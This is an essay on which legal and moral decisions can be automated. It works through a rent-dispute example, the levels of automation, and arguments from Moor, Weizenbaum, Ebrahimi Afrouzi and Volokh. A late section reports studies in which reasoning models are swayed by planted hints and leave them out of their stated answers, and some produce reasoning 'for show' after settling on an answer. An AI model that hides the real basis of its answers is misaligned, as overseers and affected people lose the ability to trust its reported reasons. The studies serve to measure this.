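# Which decisions must stay with humans, and how far legal and moral judgement can be automated

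## What is in dispute: the parts of a decision and the degrees of automation

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, choices that people used to make, such as whether to grant a loan, which patient gets a kidney, or how much a tenant owes. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's design standard, defines automation more broadly, as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. A thermostat meets that definition without controversy, but people object when the function is a judgement about what someone owes, deserves or must put up with.

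There are two competing views of such judgements. The reserved-core view is that some acts of deciding belong to humans however well machines perform. The gradual view is that people can hand over decisions to different degrees for different classes of decision, and that no part is off limits in principle. How much to hand over depends on how well the system works, how much harm a mistake does and whether the people affected consent. Both views had able defenders by the 1970s, when the most impressive programs included ones that played draughts and recommended antibiotics.

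### A claim for unpaid rent

Suppose a landlord sues for three months' rent, 3,000 in all. The tenant admits she paid nothing, but says the boiler was broken all winter and that she told him so. The local law makes rent due on the first of the month. It lets a court reduce the rent by a "reasonable" amount when a home is in disrepair, and order payment at once or in instalments.

Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, divide a trial into two stages: the court finds the facts, then applies the law to them, decides and explains. A finer division into seven steps is more useful here. Someone has to find the facts, including whether money arrived, whether the boiler failed and whether the tenant reported it. Someone has to predict whether she would keep up instalments. Someone has to choose the applicable norm, since the disrepair provision may or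 may not cover boilers, and then weigh how much of a reduction three cold months justify against a landlord who has a mortgage to pay. The court then commits itself and orders her to pay, say, 2,200 over a year. This step is easy to overlook because it adds no information, but it creates the enforceable debt. Finally, someone has to give reasons and answer for the result to the parties, to an appeal court and perhaps to the public.

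The law governs these steps in different ways. The due date is a rule, which fixes the outcome from stated facts, as a speed limit does. "Reasonable" reduction is a standard, which calls for evaluation. The choice between instalments and immediate payment is discretion, the legal freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make*, drew a related distinction between clear standards, under which every decision can be classified as correct or incorrect (a bet on a horse), and fuzzy ones, under which this is often impossible (a professor's grades). His distinction concerns checking a decision afterwards, whereas the lawyers' concerns what the law requires beforehand, but the two are closely related. Decisions under a rule usually leave a clear record of which were correct. Under a standard, that record is harder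 to read, so the justifications matter more. Where a court has discretion, two judges can make different orders and both be right.

Defenders of a reserved core will usually let software handle the early steps, at least as decision support, where a system informs or recommends and a person makes the choice. Schneier, in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, draws the boundary between factual questions, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, and questions about the right thing to do. In the rent case, the software would handle bank records and repayment forecasts, and the judge would handle everything from the weighing onwards. A defender of the gradual view might start with the same division, but she would also let software issue the order where the tenant never replies and the bank record is clear, and she would reconsider the boiler case each time the software improved. The two may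 agree entirely about what to automate this year and still disagree about whether the boundary can move.

### Four different claims

Someone who objects to a computer deciding the tenant's case may mean that machines cannot decide, that their output does not count as a decision, that they should not decide even if they could, or that they are not yet good enough. People switch between these objections, often without noticing, and evidence that would settle one can fail to affect the others.

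Whether machines can decide depends first on what deciding includes. Moor distinguished a narrow sense, just selecting a course of action, as by tossing a coin, from a broad sense that includes the investigation and evaluation beforehand. He thought computers could decide in the broad sense too, citing Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions and adjusted its scoring through play until it beat a champion. He answered the objection that real deciding must be conscious by arguing that drivers make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. Others require more of a decider, including McCall (2020), who in *Decision* treats the ability to deliberate, weigh courses of action and settle on one as something that sets humans, or at least humans and the higher animals, apart.

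Paar (2026) gives a recent lawyer's version of "cannot", arguing that AI lacks the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to give reasoned justifications, and that these are differences in kind, not in degree. Because the list includes fact-finding, Paar reserves the decision for humans from an earlier stage than Schneier does. If the claim is about performance, it implies that the failures will persist as systems improve, and repeated tests across several generations of systems would provide evidence for or against it. If AI would still lack these abilities even when its output was flawless, no test could detect the lack, and the argument is then about status or morality.

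The claim that a machine's output does not count as a decision is about status. Moor distinguished the power to decide from the ability to decide. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to, and that power comes from an election under a constitution. By the same reasoning, a legislature could give a program the power to make rent orders, or refuse it, whatever the program's ability. The relevant evidence is therefore statutes, contracts and practice, above all whether anything binds the tenant before a person acts on the output. The claim also depends on how "decision" is defined. *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2011) defines a decision as an action by an agent who is responsible for it. Moor held that computers are causally responsible for what they decide but not legally or morally so. Combining the 2011 definition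 with Moor's view of responsibility implies that a computer never decides anything, however good its legal arguments are.

The claim that a decision should not be automated, even if it could be, needs moral argument and evidence about how delegation affects people and institutions. *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges* (1977) separates the two questions in its title, and sets aside part of the practical one by assuming a computer that always gives the same decision on the same facts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, calls an AI judge "conceptually undesirable", not merely beyond present technology. Valvoda and colleagues rest part of their case on similar ground, arguing that even if models reached human-level ability, automation would risk centralising power, making the legal system more brittle and weakening the accountability of policymakers.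 These are predictions about institutions, so experience in places that automate could count for or against them. Such experience has less bearing on a claim about what human dignity requires.

Better systems could make the fourth claim out of date. Valvoda and colleagues also wrote that the language models of 2023 fell far short of what judging requires: they lacked social intuition at trial, could not take controversial moral and political decisions to develop the law, and could not justify their decisions to the public. For Moor, the relevant evidence is the record of decisions and the justifications offered for them. He cited MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections and could set out the rules behind its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its treatment recommendations acceptable. That figure means little without knowing how often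 the experts would have accepted one another's recommendations, and a similar evaluation of automated judging would need to show how often judges accept one another's decisions. Cox (2026) argues that the demand for explanation does not favour human judges, because they do not supply the kind of explanation that critics require of machines.

### What the "semantic core" would be

On the reserved-core view, the part of a decision reserved for humans is its "semantic core", the part said to depend on understanding what the facts and reasons mean, as opposed to processing the signs that express them. "Semantic core" is a convenient label, not an established technical term.

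In the tenant's case, a program might find that judgments containing phrases like "no heating" and "reported in November" tend to end in a reduction of about a quarter, and it might use this correlation to predict the next judgment very well. The judge, however, is supposed to see that living in a freezing flat is a normative reason for paying less, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of the reduction and is not just correlated with it. The argument from syntax concerns whether a system that learned from text can do this. Of the steps listed above, the supposed core covers the weighing and the reasons, and probably the choice of norm.

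Moor doubted that it helps much to ask whether a computer decides on the same basis as a human. He wrote that the answer is nearly always yes or no depending on how one describes the activity. The draughts program looks ahead as a player does, but it scores positions with a polynomial, which a player does not. He cared whether the basis reliably produced good decisions, with good justifications where those were relevant. This seems right about competence, but it is less clear that it settles the question of answerability, which does not depend on understanding in any simple way. A minister answers for thousands of decisions that she never read, and an adviser who understands a case perfectly may answer for nothing. The reserved-core view therefore rests on both competence and answerability, and an argument against one can leave the other intact.

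### Degrees of automation

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, supplied much of the vocabulary of the gradual view. *The new science of management decision* (Simon, 1960) distinguished programmed decisions, which recur often enough for an organisation to have a definite procedure for them, from non-programmed ones, which are too new, too ill-structured or too important for that. Simon regarded the two as ends of a continuum. A clerk with a manual makes programmed decisions, so the term does not imply a computer. A decision can also become more programmed once somebody works out a procedure for it. Whether a boiler falls under the disrepair provision is a non-programmed question when the first tenant raises it but not when the hundredth does, particularly in a common-law country, where the first ruling becomes a precedent for similar cases.

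Simon expected this shift to go far. In 1958 he and Allen Newell forecast that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in the visible future". Two decades later, Moor thought the evidence did not support this forecast. The boiler example also suggests a difficulty for full automation, since somebody has to decide the first case. Valvoda and colleagues discuss a proposal to replace the lower tier of judges with software and keep human judges to hear appeals, so that people would continue to develop the law.

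Simon's continuum classifies whole decisions, whereas Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a decision into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. In their model, which comes from human-factors engineering, each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic. For the selection stage, they used a ten-level scale derived from earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. The right-hand column below applies this scale to the rent claim.

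| Level | What the computer does | In the rent claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The judge works from the papers alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists every order the law allows |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It picks out three plausible orders |
| 4 | Suggests one | It proposes 2,200 in instalments |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The order goes out when the judge clicks "approve" |
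| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The order goes out after two days unless the judge stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The judge gets a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The judge can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The software selects which orders the judge sees |
| 10 | Determines everything and acts, ignoring the person | No judge has any part in it |

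A court could therefore fetch bank records automatically, have software summarise the correspondence, automate the order itself only up to level 4, and leave enforcement entirely to bailiffs. Whether such a court "uses AI to decide" is too coarse a question, because the degree of automation varies between the parts of the decision.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation mainly by their effect on the people who remain involved: their mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. Reliability and the consequences of error were secondary criteria. Complacency matters a good deal for courts and offices, even at level 5, where nothing happens without a person's approval. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, can reduce human review (a person's check of the output before or after it takes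 effect) to clicking a button. If a judge approves every draft in ten seconds, a system designed for level 5 is effectively operating near level 7.

The four stages end with implementation. They do not include giving the tenant reasons or taking responsibility for the order, which many people who argue that some decisions must stay with humans care about most.

### Weizenbaum's objection, and Moor's reply

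Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, and was troubled by how readily users credited it with intelligence. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) is the classic statement of the reserved-core view, and it distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, deciding is a computational activity that people can ultimately program, while choosing is the product of judgement, takes in emotions and other things outside mathematics, and is the capacity that makes us human. This usage is not standard, and *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* treats choosing as the more primitive of the two. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) traces the opposition of judgement and calculation to Hannah Arendt, who had complained that American policymakers of the Vietnam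 years calculated when they should have judged.

Weizenbaum and the AI pioneer John McCarthy were closer on what computers could do than their tone suggests. Weizenbaum wrote that computers could make judicial decisions, and might even reach correct ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". When McCarthy took his book to deny that computers could reason as powerfully as people, Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, protested that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's second round*, likewise placed no limit on what programs might eventually embody, including an understanding of human beings. Weizenbaum objected that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a human upbringing, which leaves its intelligence alien to certain human affairs. He accepted that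 a main point of his book was that people should not give computers some tasks. Psychotherapy was one, even if the machine "cured" people, because he feared that patients would come to regard themselves as objects.

Weizenbaum's position wavers, though. In a passage that Berry quotes in *Judging Computation* (2024), he says that the limits on computers are ultimately matters of "oughts", and then that we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom, since we do not now know how to make them wise. The repeated "now" makes this a claim about current technology, which would no longer hold if someone built a wise machine, whereas a claim about what is "always and necessarily" true would still hold. Another of his arguments does not depend on whether a wise machine can be built. Berry recounts that Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says",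 so people have no basis for challenging it.

Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused being an outsider with being incompetent. A visiting physician may treat patients better than anyone in the local community, and a computer may be good at treating infections even though it never has one. Moor then considered and rejected three general rules: that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make, that humans make more competently, or that humans cannot override. He argued against the last by imagining cars that drive themselves far more safely than people do, where accidents rise sharply whenever a passenger takes over. He thought there would then be a persuasive moral case for removing the override.

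Moor made one exception, however. He held that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or their order of priority, because we have no further goals by which to assess the result. He thought this exception was small, since people seldom revise their basic goals and values, but it may be larger than he supposed. The judge in the rent case has to weigh a cold winter against a contract, and may be unsure how much each should count even when every fact is known. Philosophers call this normative uncertainty. Cox observes that building a machine usually means fixing its objectives in advance, and argues that normative uncertainty therefore weakens the case that machines would decide better. If priorities among values are partly settled one case at a time, Moor's exception extends to ordinary judging.

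He did agree with Weizenbaum that responsibility stays with people, and he expected economic pressure to weaken it. Official titles are poor evidence of whether that has happened, because a "decision-maker" may only pass on a score and an "advisory" tool may settle nearly every case. It is more useful to ask which steps people delegated, from establishing the facts to issuing the final order, which steps they kept, and whether anything they kept ever changed an outcome. It is also useful to ask who answers for the decision and whether, if the tenant's order is wrong, someone can explain it to her and has the power to undo it.

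## A judge that only predicts text: the argument that machines lack reasons

If software orders the tenant to pay 2,200 and she asks why, an engineer could tell her which features of the file made that figure probable, while a judge could tell her that three months in a freezing flat justify taking 800 off the rent. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, a philosopher at Yale Law School, argues that only the judge's answer addresses her question, and that no AI system resembling today's could truthfully give it. Unusually, he would bar such a system from judging cases even if it were perfectly accurate, fully transparent and conscious.

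### The Martian and the syntax monster

The thought experiment starts from the work of Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher of mind, who used "stance" to mean a strategy for predicting how something will behave. Someone who takes the astrological stance predicts a person's prospects from her hour of birth, probably no better than chance. Someone who takes the physical stance uses a thing's exact physical state and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. Dennett imagined Martians so good at physics that they could observe Wall Street as particles and predict, days ahead, the ink marks that would record the closing Dow Jones average.

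Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds the syntactical stance, which involves calculating how often patterns of words occur in a vast body of existing text and using those regularities to predict new text. The predictor can give extra weight to one author's earlier work and allow for whether she is writing an email or a novel.

He then imagines two universes. In one, physical laws determine everything, and a Martian can predict every human judge's decisions word for word. In the other, statistical regularities determine all text, and a "syntax monster" can predict the decisions just as exactly from the parties' briefs and other documents. In each universe, people give the judges' jobs to the creature, which issues exactly the documents that the human judges would have written.

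Suppose one of these documents orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks on what basis. An honest Martian would have to reply that particles and forces were arranged in such a way that, had a human been presiding, the court's printer would have produced an order for ten shillings. The monster would have to reply that certain patterns of characters recur with a certain regularity in certain texts. Both replies may be true, but neither gives Tom any consideration in favour of his paying. He would be no better off with a human judge who said only that she had missed lunch, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks he could reasonably leave "with a chuckle". (Researchers dispute the well-known finding that hungry judges are harsher, but the argument does not need it.)

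We could describe the monster from the intentional stance, as a judge who wants to do justice, but this wouldn't show how it works, because Dennett allows the same description of a thermostat. By stipulation, the monster has only the syntactical stance.

Much of the argument depends on how little Tom is asking for. He needs only a reason of the kind that could justify the judge's order, even if it doesn't, or in Ebrahimi Afrouzi's phrase, one "responsive to normative inquiry". A judge who says "there is a rule" meets this standard even if she applies the rule mechanically and the rule is pointless or corrupt. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks even a tyrant's whim would meet it.

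An economist's daily market forecast, by contrast, already rests on causes and correlations, so a monster that produced the same forecast would leave nothing out. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says the same of a newspaper's literary critic, whose editor could print the monster's prediction of tomorrow's review because its basis does not matter. This seems more doubtful, since readers who learned that nobody had read the novel would probably feel cheated. Their complaint would be weaker than Tom's, though, probably because a review cannot make anyone pay ten shillings.

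### The premises

Without the Martian and the monster, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A desirable legal system requires a judge's decision to have the right outcome and also to rest on a basis that could at least hope to justify it.
2. Causes and correlations that predict a decision are not such a basis, however accurate the prediction.
3. AI systems built on data-driven computation reach their outputs through correlations, perhaps with some causal inference, and better data, design or computing power will not change this.
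4. The reasons that such a system prints with its decision are more output, and not the basis on which it reached the decision.
5. So an AI judge's decisions lack a basis that a desirable legal system requires, and people should not delegate judging to it.

The argument applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes, since the monster makes none and still has no reasons to give Tom. Most other objections to AI judges, such as bias or a lack of empathy, concern differences between human and machine performance that might shrink. The argument also applies to a transparent machine, because on this account an engineer who could trace every step of the computation would find only more correlations.

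The demand for a proper basis is the least controversial part of the argument. Appeal judges often send cases back because the reasoning was wrong, or agree with an outcome but write separately to give different reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi presents this demand as a feature that most existing legal systems have and should keep, but he accepts that a legal system could exist without it. He can therefore stay neutral on whether law must be morally justifiable to be valid, which legal philosophers dispute.

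The premises about machines are harder to defend. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says we may even assume that the machine fully understands the semantics of its own judgments. His objection is therefore that whatever the machine grasps would not be what produces the order, rather than that it lacks a "semantic core" in the sense of grasping what words mean. But it would be strange for a system to fully understand why a freezing flat is a reason to lower the rent, and then lower the rent without that understanding playing any part. He can stipulate that the monster is like this, but anyone who makes the same claim about a real system has to show that it is true.

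The scope of the argument is also uncertain. In many jurisdictions judges already copy payment orders from software, and he thinks lawyers should contest such orders on their clients' behalf. But some of this software may just add up arrears and apply a statutory rate, following a rule that people wrote without using any statistics. His premises concern data-driven systems, so they would not apply to such a program. If "there is a rule" is a good enough reason from a clerk who applies the rule without thinking, it is hard to see why it would not be good enough when a programmer has encoded the same rule.

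He says his argument does not apply to traffic lights and breathalysers because they make no legal demands. The law demands that drivers stop when the light is red, and the light only features in that demand. But a legislature could similarly enact that a tenant with a broken boiler owes whatever amount an approved model returns. That would probably be a bad statute, but the law would be making the demand and the model would only feature in it, as the traffic light does. He would need a further argument to explain why a duty may depend on a traffic light but not on a model's prediction.

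### Simulation, reckoning and judgement

Some philosophers make the broader claim that software only simulates deciding. A navigation system that announces "turn right" does not intend anyone to turn right, and a chess program can win by calculation without understanding what a game is. These philosophers often draw on John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a manual for matching characters so well that people outside think she speaks the language. Some also cite Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem as evidence that no algorithm could capture human reasoning as a whole. The theorem shows only that any sufficiently strong, consistent formal system leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable within it. It does not establish that humans can prove them all, and ordinary legal disputes, such as those over rent, rarely depend on such truths.

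Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls the Chinese Room irrelevant to his case, and he is probably wise not to rely on it. If a simulated decision were as good as a real one, the tenant might not care about the difference. A decision with no proper basis, however, gives her something specific to complain about. Some defenders of the simulation view also allow that software might one day have beliefs and intentions of its own, since they know of no principle that restricts these to biological material.

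Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing at Toronto, sets a higher standard. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he uses "reckoning" for the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and he counts both deep learning and older kinds of AI as reckoning. Judgement, according to the University of Toronto's summary of his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, is dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) gives his further condition that a system must be "existentially committed", meaning that it must be directed at reality and care about getting the facts right. In the rent case, a model that returned 2,200 without caring whether there had ever been a boiler would be reckoning.

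A bored clerk who applies the rent rules without caring would pass Ebrahimi Afrouzi's test and fail Smith's. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, similarly objects that Smith's conception is highly idealised. It may be an appropriate standard for intelligence, but its implications for when and how to deploy AI are less clear. If many competent officials fall short of that standard in routine work, falling short cannot by itself disqualify a machine.

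Chakravarti, a political theorist who studies juries, applies Smith's distinction to the criminal trial. She argues that an AI tool deals with the quantity of uncertainty, while jurors must attend to its quality and work out whether their doubt calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is too weak. She values the unease this brings because it reminds jurors that they are responsible for a punishment. Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not base his case on how deciding affects the person who decides. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), he had already rejected the argument that judges must be people who could be subject to such rulings themselves. He thought that AI judges might serve the democratic purposes behind that requirement by other means.

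Other philosophers accept that judgement and calculation differ in kind, but deny Weizenbaum's claim that calculation is replacing judgement. They argue that it cannot, because people must use judgement to select the data, define success and interpret the output. Anyone who relies on the output trusts those earlier judgements, often without knowing what they were.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi cites a study in which Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues compared two ways of labelling data for systems that detect rule violations, such as hate speech on social media. Annotators judged either whether a post exhibited hate speech or whether it violated a rule against hate speech. People were more lenient when asked about the rule, and models trained on those answers matched human decisions better. Ebrahimi Afrouzi takes this to show that an AI moderator only predicts what people would decide, and that progress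 consists of finding better predictors. But the study also shows that people's normative judgements, and somebody's choice of question, affect every decision the system makes to flag a post.

A model trained on past rent cases would depend on past judges' reasons in the same way. It is hard to say whether that helps the tenant. "Courts usually take off about a quarter in cases like yours" is a correlation, but in a common-law court it is also close to an argument from precedent, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi counts precedent as normative material. A precedent matters, however, only when the earlier case was alike in the respects that justify the reduction, and similar wording in the two judgments is not enough. Whether a model responds to the relevant similarities is at least partly an empirical question.

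### Volokh's persuasion test

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that we should evaluate a judicial opinion and ignore how it was produced. He proposes a blind competition in which a program and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same tasks, and a panel of experts assesses the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. For judging, the criterion is how often the opinions persuade the panel, perhaps made up of retired judges, to agree with the result. For fact-finding, he would instead use recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth.

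Volokh also describes how such a program might choose an outcome. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each result open to the court, then issue the one that a given audience found most persuasive. If the panel scored the program's best opinion for 2,200 at 0.6, its best for 2,500 at 0.5 and its best for the full 3,000 at 0.3, the tenant would owe 2,200.

Volokh thinks this test answers the objection that machines cannot truly follow rules. He imagines Judge Hal, whose programmers gave it the rules of law and instructions for applying them, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against binding precedents. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, we should prefer Robby. He applies the same reasoning to wisdom and compassion, because litigants need wise judgments, whether or not the judge is wise.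 Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, directs a similar argument at textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a statute as written. He imagines a new republic in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state language model applies them and gives advisory opinions in advance. Textualists, he argues, have to welcome this arrangement.

Volokh and Ebrahimi Afrouzi disagree about what reasons an AI judge must give. Volokh would require it only to give reasons that support its result, not to explain why it reached that result, and he accepts that the two might differ. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that supporting reasons are too easy to produce. A bystander could write a good justification for the Martian's order, and Tom could still point out that the order itself came from the arrangement of particles.

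Volokh could answer that we should then stop caring about the basis for a decision, given how cheap and quick justice might become. In what may be his best argument, Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that many cases have no single right answer in advance. Several reductions in rent might be defensible, and once a court has ordered 2,200, that figure is right partly because it came out of a process people can defend. A process that decides on reasons has a defence that a process running on correlations lacks. Having human judges reconsider each machine decision from scratch might repair the defect, but it would make the machine redundant. Limiting this to appeals would not help, because every loser would have a ground for appeal, and overworked judges might approve whatever the software had written. As for cost and speed, he blames court backlogs on underfunding, which is a political choice.

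The point about process is strong, but a process can be defensible even when it gives no reasons for a particular outcome. Some jurisdictions settle tied elections by drawing lots. Nothing about the winner explains why she won, yet the loser has little cause for complaint because there was a good reason to use a lottery. A legislature might also have good reasons to use an AI judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi can fairly respond that lots suit cases where the claims are equal, and that the tenant went to court because she thinks her claim is better.

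Volokh's test has its own weakness. His program picks the result most likely to persuade its audience, although he condemns human judges who pick the result most likely to please voters. He trusts a panel of retired judges to resist manipulation, and asks what more anyone could want from an opinion than for such people to accept its reasoning. But a program that searches millions of drafts for the most persuasive one will also find any blind spots the panel shares. If the panel has none, choosing the most persuasive result is close to choosing the one with the best argument, which is roughly what a conscientious judge would say she does.

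Some critics think no improvement in the test would help. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* quotes the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr, who held that "the process is the point of the exercise". In the same article, Ryan Calo, another law professor, says that an algorithm could have produced *Dred Scott* or *Korematsu*, two now-notorious US Supreme Court decisions, but would not have known decades later that it had misjudged.

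### Brains, juries and the charge of proving too much

A human judge's brain also has a purely causal description. If physical causes disqualify the Martian's ruling, they might seem to disqualify hers.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that this would not defend AI judges, since it would discredit human courts as well. He also thinks that it compares different levels. Neurons correspond to the electrical activity in a computer's circuits, while an algorithm's statistical processing is a higher-level phenomenon whose human counterpart is conscious normative reasoning. On his account, the judge is reasoning at that higher level while the machine is finding correlations. He adds that philosophers widely agree that mental phenomena such as normative reasoning do not reduce to the underlying brain processes, whereas algorithms do reduce to their circuits.

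He is right that we should compare like with like, but the same principle can be used against his argument. If reasoning about rent can emerge from neurons that cannot individually reason about it, we have to ask whether something comparable could emerge from a large enough statistical computation. "It correlates" may be a true description of the arithmetic, but there may also be a higher-level description of what the system does. Saying that algorithms reduce to their circuits but minds do not reduce to brains assumes the difference in dispute.

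A more modest form of the objection is that human judges do not know their own reasons. Volokh thinks people often cannot say with confidence why they believed a witness or how they exercised their discretion, and that they react first and then look for a persuasive explanation. Cox adds that judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that such doubts call for humility and may support a strong case against the death penalty. He denies that they are grounds to stop asking for reasons, because people can usually tell much better outcomes from much worse ones in advance.

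He worries most about the objection that juries deliberate in secret and give no reasons. He sketches three replies without fully endorsing any of them. Juries may only settle questions of fact, for which correlations are good enough, though he sees that this would also allow an AI juror. Each juror's vote may have a normative basis even if the verdict as a whole does not. Or the jurors' secret reasons, unlike the machine's printed ones, may at least be real. If all three fail, he is prepared to limit his argument to trials without juries. For Chakravarti, though, the jury is the clearest case of a decision that only humans can make. Their concerns evidently differ, since she wants people who feel the weight of a verdict and bear responsibility for it, while he wants the verdict to have a basis that could be given to Tom as an answer.

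### Whether "correlation" describes a current language model

In the bluntest version of the correlation claim, *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that a language model's judgement is simply a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word), and that the model can defend that judgement only by generating more text that sounds plausible.

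This describes the output accurately but explains less about how the model produces it. Shanahan wrote an often-quoted statement of the reductionist view: a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it does at a fundamental level is predict sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says that he never meant to endorse reductionism. In the strict sense, a language model is a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution, and it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. He thinks it is open to debate how far words like "know" suit the larger system. Developers also now train models by trial and error, rewarding answers that pass a check, such as a program that runs, so "it predicts what a person would write" leaves out part of how current models arrive at their answers.

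Lawyers used to make the more testable claim that machines would miss new features of a case that any person would recognise as relevant. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments that asked people and language models whether someone had broken a rule. The interesting cases are those where a rule's wording and purpose conflict, as when an ambulance enters a park that bans vehicles. Both affected the answers of at least some models, as they do with people. These effects persisted with newly written scenarios and after changes to the instructions that should have made no difference.

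Ebrahimi Afrouzi could accept all of this, since the monster would match human answers too. But if no behaviour can count against the premise that machines only correlate, none can support it either, so the premise has to rest on evidence about how the systems work inside. He derives it from the general design of AI, in which every system predicts events from past patterns. That describes how engineers build such systems and what they aim for, but it doesn't establish what a trained model is responding to when it lowers the rent.

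### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers can more easily investigate the premise that a model's printed reasons are not the basis of its decision. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and we might expect a faithful explanation to mention it.

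The explanation often leaves it out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in 87.5% of the working but in only 28.6% of the answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports wider gaps for three models:

| Model | Hint acknowledged in the working | Hint acknowledged in the answer |
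|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These figures also come from keyword matching, so they are only a rough estimate of the gap. Two other ways of scoring faithfulness in the same study gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, which suggests that researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. The models are also not the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse.

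Even so, the results are a problem for Volokh's judge. A litigant reads the opinion, which corresponds to the model's answer, and the answer tends to leave out the hint. *Lie to Me* also found lower faithfulness for hints that exert social pressure than for hints that involve breaking a rule. An eminent expert's support for the landlord could exert such pressure, and the tenant might never learn that it decided her case.

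A model's written reasoning is not fully reliable either. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites earlier research by Anthropic, which found faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some types of hint in models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also describes a 2026 experiment that probed models' internal activations and found that some had reached an answer early and then went on producing reasoning for show. This finding supports Ebrahimi Afrouzi's suspicion of printed reasons, but it doesn't show what determined the answer.

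*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the method, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a mention does not prove the hint had any influence. For example, a professor's opinion might prompt a model to look harder for points in favour of her option, and its written reasoning might then accurately report the points that decided its answer without mentioning her opinion. The experiments used fairly small models, the largest with eight billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the biggest systems, but the logical argument does not depend on model size.

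Ebrahimi Afrouzi's premise is that the printed reasons are never the basis for the decision. The experiments suggest that they sometimes are not, at rates that differ between models and between hints, as a defender of the gradual view would expect. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could object that a professor's say-so is only a cause, and that a model which reported it faithfully would be giving Tom the engineer's answer. But the same method works with proper reasons. A court could remove from the file the tenant's evidence that she reported the broken boiler, and see whether the reduction shrinks and whether the opinion explains the change. It could repeat this a hundred times with small variations, which nobody can do with a human judge, who remembers the last version. If the reduction reliably depended on what the landlord knew, for the reason the opinion gave, it would be hard to argue that the opinion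 was just more text. The separate objection that the machine does not answer for the order could still be made.

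## A right to a human decision, or to a better one

Suppose a court ran those tests and found that its software reduced the rent for exactly the reasons it printed. The tenant might still want a person to decide her case, and some philosophers and lawyers think she should have a right to one. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation already grants a limited version of such a right, but that doesn't show what justifies the right or how far it should extend. The proposed justifications differ, and some would no longer hold if the software became good enough.

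### What a human judge might add

The most familiar justification is that people deserve an explanation. The legal philosopher Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, derives this from the rule of law, specifically the requirement that officials apply the law they have announced. This requirement ought to favour machines, because human officials often fail to meet it. He cites an example from *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in which one US judge admitted 5% of asylum applicants and another admitted 88%, though cases were assigned to judges at random. A program with no random element would reach the same decision on identical files.

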